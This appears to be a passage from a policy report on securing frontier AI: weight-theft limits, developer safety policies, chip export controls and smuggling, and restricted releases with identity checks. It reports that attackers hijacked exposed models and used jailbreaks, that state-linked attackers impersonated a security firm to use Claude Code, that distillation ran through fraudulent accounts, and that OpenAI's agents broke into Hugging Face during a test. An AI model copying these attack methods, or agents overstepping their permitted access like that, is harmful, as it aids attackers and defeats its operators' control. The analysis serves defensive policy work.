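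The thief could cut the time to about 52 days by compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter, probably with some loss of quality. But he has to share the limit with the company's ordinary traffic. If customers' answers use half of it, copying the uncompressed weights takes 210 days.

The limit only slows a thief down, so the company must also look for theft. If staff compare outgoing data each week with what customers received, a thief can take at most 70 gigabytes, or less than 7% of the model, before the first check. That is probably too little to run the model.

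RAND's experts disagreed heatedly over this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought it would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. The example suggests why both views are plausible. Ten gigabytes holds roughly 1.7 billion words of plain text, enough to send about 330,000 customers 5,000 words each. A company with hundreds of millions of users, or one that sells video, would need a far higher limit or many separate sites. Each site would hold its own copy of the weights, so a thief who broke into ten sites could take a different tenth from each and have the full set in under 11 days. To prevent this, the company would have to monitor all its sites together.

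A data limit also does not stop a thief from carrying out the weights on a portable drive, since a pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte. It does not protect copies stored elsewhere either. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which would fail even SL2. Technical know-how takes up so little data that it can pass through any practical limit. An administrator who can change the setting can also raise the limit, which is one reason to enforce it in hardware.

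Attackers can also use a model without copying it. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (October 2026) described an attack tool that the security company Symantec had caught with a decoy AI service. The tool searched the internet for poorly protected models and used them to plan and run further break-ins. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval, including stealing databases and installing software to mine cryptocurrency. The model's owner paid for the computing, and the attackers avoided the account bans they would have faced as ordinary customers.

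Those instructions were text and would use very little of a limit of 10 gigabytes a day. The owner could cut the hijackers off after discovering them, but nobody can withdraw control from a thief who has a copy of the weights. Some hijackers were also using commercial models with safeguards, so they had added a jailbreak to their instructions.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic says its original 2023 policy required the company to introduce stricter safeguards, including some against weight theft, if a model passed a certain level of ability. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

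On weight security, there is a large difference between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it promises to do itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) recommends that all frontier developers reach roughly SL4 on RAND's security scale once models can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. For itself, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, covering more kinds of dangerous use. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, which is separate from RAND's, and its protections include security controls and filters on what users can ask and get.

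Anthropic again recommends roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Its own plan for that stage includes "moonshot" research into unusual ways of stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, and detailed logs of its AI development that AI systems would search for threats. Anthropic says it had launched the moonshot projects by 2 April 2026, but starting research is a much earlier stage than having working defences.

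In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. He sees almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. Anthropic argues in its defence that one developer cannot make the world safe alone, and that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

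This defence has some merit for theft, because a thief needs only one copy. Suppose five companies have equally capable models. Four of them each have a 1% yearly chance of losing their weights, and the fifth has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one model is stolen is about 23% a year. If the four careful companies made their security perfect, it would still be 20%. If the weakest company matched the others, it would fall to about 5%. But the defence is weaker when the models are not equally capable. If one company's model is clearly ahead, a thief can't get that level of ability anywhere else, so that company's security matters a great deal whatever its competitors do.

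Google DeepMind has also used RAND's levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could help people make biological weapons and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. SL2 makes sense for the first group if the people who most need a model's help with a weapon are also poor hackers. That reasoning is weaker if a skilled thief sells the model or posts it online.

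OpenAI's promises became more specific as it developed GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. SecurityBrief Asia reported that these included stronger protection and encryption for the weights, restricted network access and isolated test environments. Encryption helps most while the weights are in storage or moving between machines, because they normally have to be decrypted for the model to run. RAND's experts therefore strongly favoured confidential computing, a hardware technique that protects data during use, although it was not ready for commercial service in 2024.

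OpenAI had also tightened security because some of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. It restarted a large training run on 28 August after putting new requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). That document discusses people misusing Astra and Astra acting without authorisation, but not weight theft. The same measures could still help against thieves, since restricting how an AI agent can send data out of a network also restricts an intruder. However, OpenAI said that meeting the new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

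Models like Astra could also make RAND's levels outdated. RAND rated attackers as they were in 2024, when mainly states had large stocks of flaws unknown to the software's makers. OpenAI reports that Astra found such flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. If criminals obtained a model like this without its safeguards, a company secured to SL3 might face attacks that RAND expected only at SL4. Defenders can use similar models to find and fix the flaws first, and it is unclear which side will gain more. Even so, the theft of one model could make the next theft easier.

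### Terrorists or states

Developers have to decide which thieves they are trying to stop. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang focus on stopping terrorists and insiders. They consider it implausible that a company could keep out a determined superpower. They rely on deterrence to restrain rival states, in which each state knows that others could sabotage its AI projects if it tried to dominate them. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, instead regarded theft by the Chinese state as a central danger that American companies were doing far too little to prevent. He expected superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage.

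Reliable goal-setting strengthens the case for stopping theft by terrorists more than theft by superpowers. A superpower has scientists who can supervise an erratic model and correct its mistakes, and it probably has strong models of its own. A small terrorist group usually has neither, so a dependable stolen model would increase its capabilities more. Threats of retaliation may also fail to deter people who expect to die. Developers can act on this now, because SL3 covers well-funded terrorists and insiders, and RAND's experts broadly agreed on what it requires.

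A state could do more with a stolen model than any terrorist group. It may have enough chips to run many thousands of copies, and a ruler with obedient AI systems would depend less on soldiers and officials who might refuse his orders. Reliable goal-setting would also remove one reason for a government not to steal a powerful model, the fear of losing control of it.

A state that steals model weights may also let them leak to others. RAND notes that several American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which infected about 200,000 computers in 150 countries, used a hacking tool that had leaked from one of them, the National Security Agency. Model weights are far larger than a hacking tool, but once someone posts them online, anyone can copy them. Keeping weights away from terrorists may therefore require protecting them from some states too.

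Which state is stealing also matters. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends between $400 million and $800 million a year on cyber operations. North Korea has skilled hackers but no leading AI industry, so it has more to gain from a stolen model than the United States or China. It also has less trade to lose if other countries punish it. SL4 would stop most ordinary operations by state groups of this kind, so it could be worth the cost even if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right that nobody can stop a superpower's best effort.

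The level of security Anthropic recommends depends partly on politics. It recommends that companies outside a credible, industry-wide system of safety rules defend against the strongest plausible attackers. Parties inside such a system, it says, need not treat one another as threats to their weights. If the United States and China both joined one, their companies could concentrate on defending against smaller states, criminals and terrorists. Without an agreement, a company that wants to keep a superpower out needs something close to SL5. RAND found in 2024 that nobody could protect a model to that level while it was interacting with the internet. A developer worried mainly about superpowers might therefore have to keep its strongest model on an isolated network and sell only weaker ones, giving up much of the revenue that pays for training.

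## Controlling the chips that train and run AI

The chips that train and run AI models are easier to control than model weights, which are only data, because inspectors can count chips and customs officers can seize them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its plan for halting the most advanced AI work on controlling these chips. They are expensive and specialised, a leading developer needs thousands of them, and few companies can make them. In 2025, 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip, cost about $500,000. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues) likens AI chips to uranium, because governments can limit who builds nuclear weapons by controlling the uranium supply.

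Governments have four main ways to use this advantage. They can require a licence for each export and record where the chips go, or check a chip's location by timing its replies to signals. They could also require chips that stop working without regular permission, or limit how many chips a customer can link together. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) graded how ready such measures were. Shipment tracking got a high grade, meaning it faced no technical obstacles. Hardware location tracking and on-chip usage limits got low grades, meaning they lacked even working prototypes.

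### Export licences

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. An exporter tells officials who will get the chips and for what purpose, and the officials approve or refuse the export. Investigators can check the paperwork later.

Until January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would deny licenses to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The new policy covers chips with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and total processing performance below 21,000. Total processing performance is roughly the number of operations a chip does per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Exporters must certify that the sales won't delay American orders, and an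 independent American laboratory must test the chips. Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An exporter may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to American customers, so the limit rises with American sales.

In practice, Beijing's import restrictions limited H200 sales to China more than the US licence did. Washington had approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports to push its companies towards Chinese chips, according to Reuters reports cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, not yet cleared to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, but gave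 no reason. Washington still bans exports of the more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

Licences also missed customers who used chips without buying them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips appeared free to rent time on them in other countries. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew to meet the demand. A 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but left unclear whether renting out computing power counted.

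The Bureau tried to close this gap with a rule issued on 19 November 2026 (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from other restricted countries such as Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates the limit to about 750 H100s or H200s. The rule counts linked data centres together, so splitting the work between them does not avoid the limit. Operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

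National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a US rule that now requires a licence for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. American-owned buyers are exempt if the parties file monthly reports naming the buyer, destination, product and quantity. The rule also repealed the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government had never enforced and which would have put export controls on some model weights.

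The rule may not survive a lawsuit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau used to advise cloud companies that providing computing power was not an export. The Bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to have that authority.

### Smuggling

Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Those chips would have made up about 10% of China's capacity for training models and 6% of its capacity for running them. Higher estimates put the shares at 40% and 30%.

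Smugglers commonly route chips through a shell company in Malaysia or another third country. The company imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears, as a researcher explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. Transformer also cites a *Financial Times* investigation that traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months. The Bureau lacks the staff and money to follow many such shipments.

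The criminal cases involve larger sums, but so far they are accusations. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes an arrest on 1 October over servers worth more than $300 million. The servers' paperwork listed Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations. The article also cites a Reuters report that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had arranged at least $7.5 billion in shipments of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. Megaspeed says it obeys export law.

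At the 2025 price of an H100, $7.5 billion would buy about 240,000 chips. The real number would probably be lower, because buyers of smuggled goods pay extra and usually buy whole servers. Nvidia said in October 2026 that the known diversion was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had. That could be true for a country with a large chip supply of its own, but the same shipments could still transform what a smaller buyer can do.

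### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are meant to detect chips that have been moved from the address on the licence. A server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, so the server can identify the chip. The server then measures how long the exchange took.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow network can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a smuggler gains nothing by delaying the reply.

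A smuggler could beat the location check by extracting the chip's secret key and putting it in a machine near the server, if the chip's defences allowed it. He could also disconnect the chip. The manufacturer would notice that it had stopped responding, but perhaps only after it was in use in China. A chip can also stay in a permitted location and serve a forbidden customer over the internet, so location checks don't replace the rule on remote access.

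The technology has advanced quickly since Barnett and colleagues graded it. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated an optional software feature that estimates a chip's location from signal delays. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), the software collects data on network delay, power use and temperature, then signs the data with a certificate stored in the chip. The customer still has to install the software and keep it running, so it falls short of the tamper-resistant hardware that got the low grade.

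Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the approved version does not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote shut-off. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) lists site inspections, sworn statements and signal checks as acceptable ways to comply. Sworn statements look weakest, since a shell company that relabels crates would presumably also sign a false statement.

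The semiconductor industry's association called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, found that signal checks would be the cheapest of the three options.

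In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to put the act into the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), the version of the Overwatch Act that a House committee approved in January would also let Congress veto individual licences.

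### Building limits into the chips

The Chip Security Act would help officials find a diverted chip but not turn it off. They could do that with periodic authorisation, in which an authority would send each chip a new digitally signed licence every 30 days, say. The chip would check the signature and reset an internal counter. If no valid licence arrived, it would slow down and stop. A smuggler could then use a chip for at most 30 days after the authority stopped licensing it. Foster plans to propose a law like this in 2027, requiring advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting.

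Chips already in use do not have these features and will stay useful for years. A state that owns thousands of the newer chips could take some apart to look for a way to disable the counter, and a method that worked on one might work on every chip of the same design. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could license smuggled chips, and whoever controlled the authority could shut down data centres in other countries. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies. A chip that needs permission from the US government would be even harder to sell abroad, and the lost sales would go to manufacturers outside the system.

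Limits on linking chips can slow the training of large models, because developers split the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If the connections are slow, the chips have to wait for one another. American rules from 2022 used connection speed as one of their tests. A manufacturer could pass that test by slowing a chip's connections without changing the rest of the chip, and developers can partly compensate for slow connections with training methods that exchange less data. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the test in favour of performance density, or processing power relative to the chip's area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

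Scher and colleagues propose a cruder limit that needs no new chip design. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would do about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, a fifth of the largest training run their plan would allow. Inspectors could enforce the limit in large data centres, where Barnett and colleagues consider monitoring technically ready, but they would struggle to find a cluster just over the limit, such as 17 H100s in a warehouse.

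These limits on linking chips do little to stop someone who only wants to run a finished model, because a copy often fits on one server with eight chips and doesn't need to exchange data with other copies.

### Frontier and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains why chip controls suit some purposes and not others. She separates policies with a frontier target, which concern the most advanced systems of the day, from policies with a fixed-capability target, which concern a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the American power grid. Building the most advanced system costs more each year, while matching any level that developers have already reached costs less and less.

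Toner thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for reducing the number of organisations that can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. She doubts that features built into the chips would stop terrorists, but thinks they might help the United States and China verify an agreement. She thinks that trying to keep a fixed level of capability out of reach indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive surveillance of ever smaller amounts of computing power. She would rather use the delay before a capability spreads to build defences.

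The smuggling estimates fit her distinction. If 140,000 smuggled chips made up a tenth of China's training capacity, the controls could still be holding back China's largest projects. The same chips would equip 8,750 small groups with 16 each. A control that lets through a few per cent of the world's chips can still hold back frontier projects, but it fails against an attacker who needs only a few chips.

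### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Suppose the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls k-fold each year. It then takes ln(1000) / ln(k) years to fall from $1 billion to $1 million, a factor of 1,000. A control that multiplies an attacker's costs by ten delays the attacker by ln(10) / ln(k) years, as shown in the last column of the table.

| Yearly fall in cost (k) | Time from $1 billion to $1 million | Delay from a tenfold higher cost |
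|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 3.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 16 | 2.5 years | 10 months |
| 60 | 1.7 years | 7 months |

The lowest rate is close to a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Epoch AI, the research institute where Ho works, has published estimates of three- to sixfold. In December 2025, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to which Scher belongs, estimated a rate of 16- to 60-fold. That team measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a level that an earlier model had already reached. Catching up is easier, partly because developers can train on the earlier model's answers.

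The uncertainty is large even within one study. Ho and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so the thousandfold fall could take about 4 to 12 years. Researchers also infer these rates from general tests of ability, and a developer can raise a model's score by training on similar questions without making it better at a real task. The compute needed for a specific dangerous skill might fall faster or slower than the average. The estimates cover only the compute used in training. Falling chip prices would reduce costs further, while salaries and data might not get cheaper at all. Toner's rule of thumb, which fits the faster rates better, is that often only a couple of years separate a task that needs a world-class cluster from one that runs on a high-end gaming chip.

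Better algorithms would weaken the 16-chip limit by reducing the computation needed to train a given model. By Scher and colleagues' figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 20 times what 16 H100s could do in a year. If the computation needed fell threefold a year, 16 H100s could train an equally good model in a year-long run after 2.7 years of progress. If it fell 16-fold a year, they could do so after 13 months of progress. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some research into better algorithms, which is far harder to police than a large collection of chips.

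### Dependable older models

Reliable goal-setting would weaken one of the main arguments for strict chip controls. Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly because they fear that misaligned systems will take over, and Toner says her case against nonproliferation doesn't apply to that danger. With reliable goal-setting, controls on the largest clusters would mainly serve to limit how many governments and companies could use the strongest systems for their own ends. That would still matter if, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue, such systems could give one state lasting dominance.

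The same advance would make chip controls less effective against small groups. Some older models may contain the knowledge needed for each step of a harmful plan but drift from the goal along the way. In the first section's example, greater reliability raised the success rate of a 50-step plan from about 0.5% to about 95%. An attacker with a good method of goal-setting might therefore be able to use an older model instead of waiting for a better one to become affordable.

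If that model cost a tenth as much, the attack would become affordable 2.1 years sooner at k = 3, or 7 months sooner at k = 60. This would exactly cancel the delay from a control that raised costs tenfold. The effect would be smaller if the method worked only on the newest models, or if the older model lacked a skill the plan required.

Attackers still need chips to run a model, however cheap it was to train. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. Much the same applies to a criminal group. If each chip could run 10 AI agents at once, a group with 16 chips could run 160 agents, while a state with 10,000 chips could run 100,000. Barnett and colleagues say that once developers have trained dangerous systems, controls need to focus on running them. On this view, chip controls remain useful long after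 the cost of training has fallen sharply.

This is a good reply for attacks whose scale depends on the number of agents, such as breaking into thousands of companies at once or running individual scams on millions of people. It is much weaker for a biological attack, because a few agents working for months might help design a pathogen, which would then spread without any chips.

Attackers can also use chips they do not own. American rules let a foreign data centre rent up to 750 chips to a Chinese company without a licence. Those chips would cost more than $20 million to buy, and the limit does not apply to most customers from other countries. Unless the cloud provider checks its customers, a small group could rent far more chips than it could smuggle. The group could also hijack poorly protected models, as the attackers in Symantec's decoy case tried to do.

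The compute needed to run a model of a given ability will probably fall too. If it fell threefold a year, in three years 16 chips could do what takes 432 today. Defenders' chips would also do more, so chip controls could preserve defenders' advantage in attacks where both sides depend on computing power, but the controls could not keep a small group's capacity below any fixed level.

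## Checking who may use the strongest models

A small group that cannot buy or smuggle enough chips can still open an account with a company that runs a strong model. An ordinary account doesn't make the group a holder, but the company may wrongly trust a malicious customer and lift its safeguards for them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each considered one of their models too good at breaking into computers to give everyone full access, and they chose different ways to decide who would get it.

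### Two restricted releases

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April but did not release it to the public. The model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't know about, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It chose them for the systems they look after, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Once partners had access, they faced few restrictions. Automated classifiers monitored their exchanges for misuse but did not block any, according to *Project Glasswing*, hugobowne's summary of the model's safety documentation.

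Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in June, as Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported, bringing the total to roughly 200. If each let 50 people use the model, Anthropic would depend on 10,000 people and on their employers' judgement in choosing them.

The restrictions had already failed once by then. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* cites a Bloomberg report that a group of outsiders was using Mythos regularly. They relied on someone who had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for another company. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the group said it only wanted to try the model, and it had reportedly asked for simple things such as websites. Anthropic said it had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's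 systems. Classifiers that look for misuse would struggle to find such users, because their requests are harmless.

When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it withheld certain abilities instead of the whole model. Ordinary customers could use Astra for general work, but its safeguards blocked advanced security work such as turning unknown flaws into working attacks. Only a small group of "alpha testers" who protect critical infrastructure got its full cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered release annoyed customers and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised.

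Other security professionals must apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for people who defend computer systems. The table shows its levels in late November, as OpenAI described them.

| Level | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Astra and other general models, with normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals from some other models, but not from Astra |
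| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals from Astra; a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber; the newer GPT-6 Cyber after a separate approval |

In September OpenAI said Blue members would get access to Astra for advanced security work after the testers, but nearly three months later it was still working on this. Access widened faster for large institutions. By November OpenAI was supplying its cyber models to NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, according to its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, it also pledged $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for essential services. In December it opened GPT-6 Cyber to eligible customers of Amazon's cloud service.

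OpenAI has acknowledged and corrected a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It apologised but did not say how many accounts there were. The fault probably exposed less than the Mythos breach did, because Blue membership does not loosen Astra's safeguards.

### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

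Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to its statement (quoted in Willison, 2026), because it had no way to verify users' nationality in real time (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*).

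An access restriction was therefore the immediate reason for the shutdown. The government gave no details of its security concern in its letter, but Mitchell connects the concern to the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Mythos 5 came back first, for a group of American organisations with separate government approval. The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the order, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

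*Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers of Mythos Preview, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept their access throughout, while ENISA lost its own. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, lawyers at Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Such controls would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, but they would do little to separate defenders from attackers, because they would exclude ENISA's analysts and admit an American criminal.

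### Know-your-customer rules, step by step

Banks have long had to verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious payments. An AI provider can adapt these know-your-customer rules in five steps. Suppose an engineer at a water company applies to Daybreak on her own behalf.

1. **Identity.** OpenAI requires her to be at least 18, have a paid plan and verify who she is. She also needs a physical security key, which makes her account harder to steal.
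2. **Stated purpose.** She explains what work she wants to do. She may test only systems that she owns or has explicit permission to test. OpenAI also uses legal attestations, formal statements that an applicant can be held to, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.
3. **Risk tier.** OpenAI decides how much to unlock. Reviewing the company's code fits Blue. Building an attack to prove that a flaw is real needs Red, so her employer would have to apply. Tiers can also be stricter than the standard one: Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.
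4. **Monitoring.** OpenAI checks whether her use fits what it approved. GPT-6 Cyber checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.
5. **Withdrawal.** She can lose access if she switches off the required account security or breaks the rules. She may reapply, but OpenAI does not promise to readmit her.

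The second step is the hardest to verify because proving her identity with a passport doesn't show who owns the server she wants to test.

Daybreak's rules are company policy, and an attempt to make similar checks compulsory for cloud providers stalled. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks rested on a 2021 order, but they were also still only a proposal then. The November 2026 rule on remote access doesn't fill this gap because it doesn't cover a criminal group renting a few servers.

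### How many mistakes to expect

Even an accurate check makes many mistakes when malicious applicants are rare. Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. The provider's check catches 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 2% of the others.

| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 999,900 |
| Rejected | 95 | 19,998 |
| Admitted | 5 | 979,902 |

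The provider turns away about 20,000 legitimate users, or roughly 210 for each malicious one it stops, so a rejected applicant is almost certainly legitimate. The check still greatly reduces the share of malicious users, from one in 10,000 applicants to about one in 196,000 people admitted.

Allowing appeals would help legitimate users who were refused access, but it would also let in more malicious ones. If a second reviewer cleared 90% of the refused legitimate users and 5% of the refused malicious ones, only about 2,000 legitimate users would remain shut out, while the number of malicious users with access would rise from 5 to about 10.

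Tiers are a cheaper way to reduce wrongful rejections. Suppose only 10,000 people wanted the dangerous abilities, including all 100 malicious users. If the provider checked only those 10,000, it would wrongly reject 198 people and still admit 5 malicious users.

These figures assume that each person applies once. A malicious applicant who could reapply under new names, with a fresh 5% chance each time, would have a better than even chance of getting in within 14 tries. The rates are also hypothetical. A provider can count successful appeals but can't easily count the malicious users it never noticed, so it will probably overestimate its catch rate.

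### Espionage and copying

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign. The group attacked about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers had posed as employees of a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic found the campaign through its monitoring, closed the accounts and warned the victims, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

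A stricter identity check might have caused the attackers some trouble. But a state can set up a real company with real employees, and a campaign like this needs only a few accounts. To expose the lie, Anthropic would have had to ask the target organisations whether they had agreed to the tests.

Copying through distillation depends much more on having many accounts. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but a competitor can do it without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The figures are Anthropic's own, and it competes with all three companies.

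Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy customer could reach in a month, and each request can look harmless on its own. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model trained on many ordinary answers about coding and defence may learn skills that also help with attacks. Such a copy is unlikely to inherit the original's safeguards. Its owner now holds a model of their own, much as if they had stolen the original's weights, although the copy may be weaker.

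OpenAI detected several such campaigns in 2026 and acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one that began in early July and tried to extract the private reasoning a model works through before it answers. This reasoning is useful to copiers because, in OpenAI's internal study, models trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than models trained on summaries of it.

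OpenAI says it has since made the reasoning much harder to extract. In its own tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54% of the time against the original Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers can still see the ordinary answers, because they pay for them.

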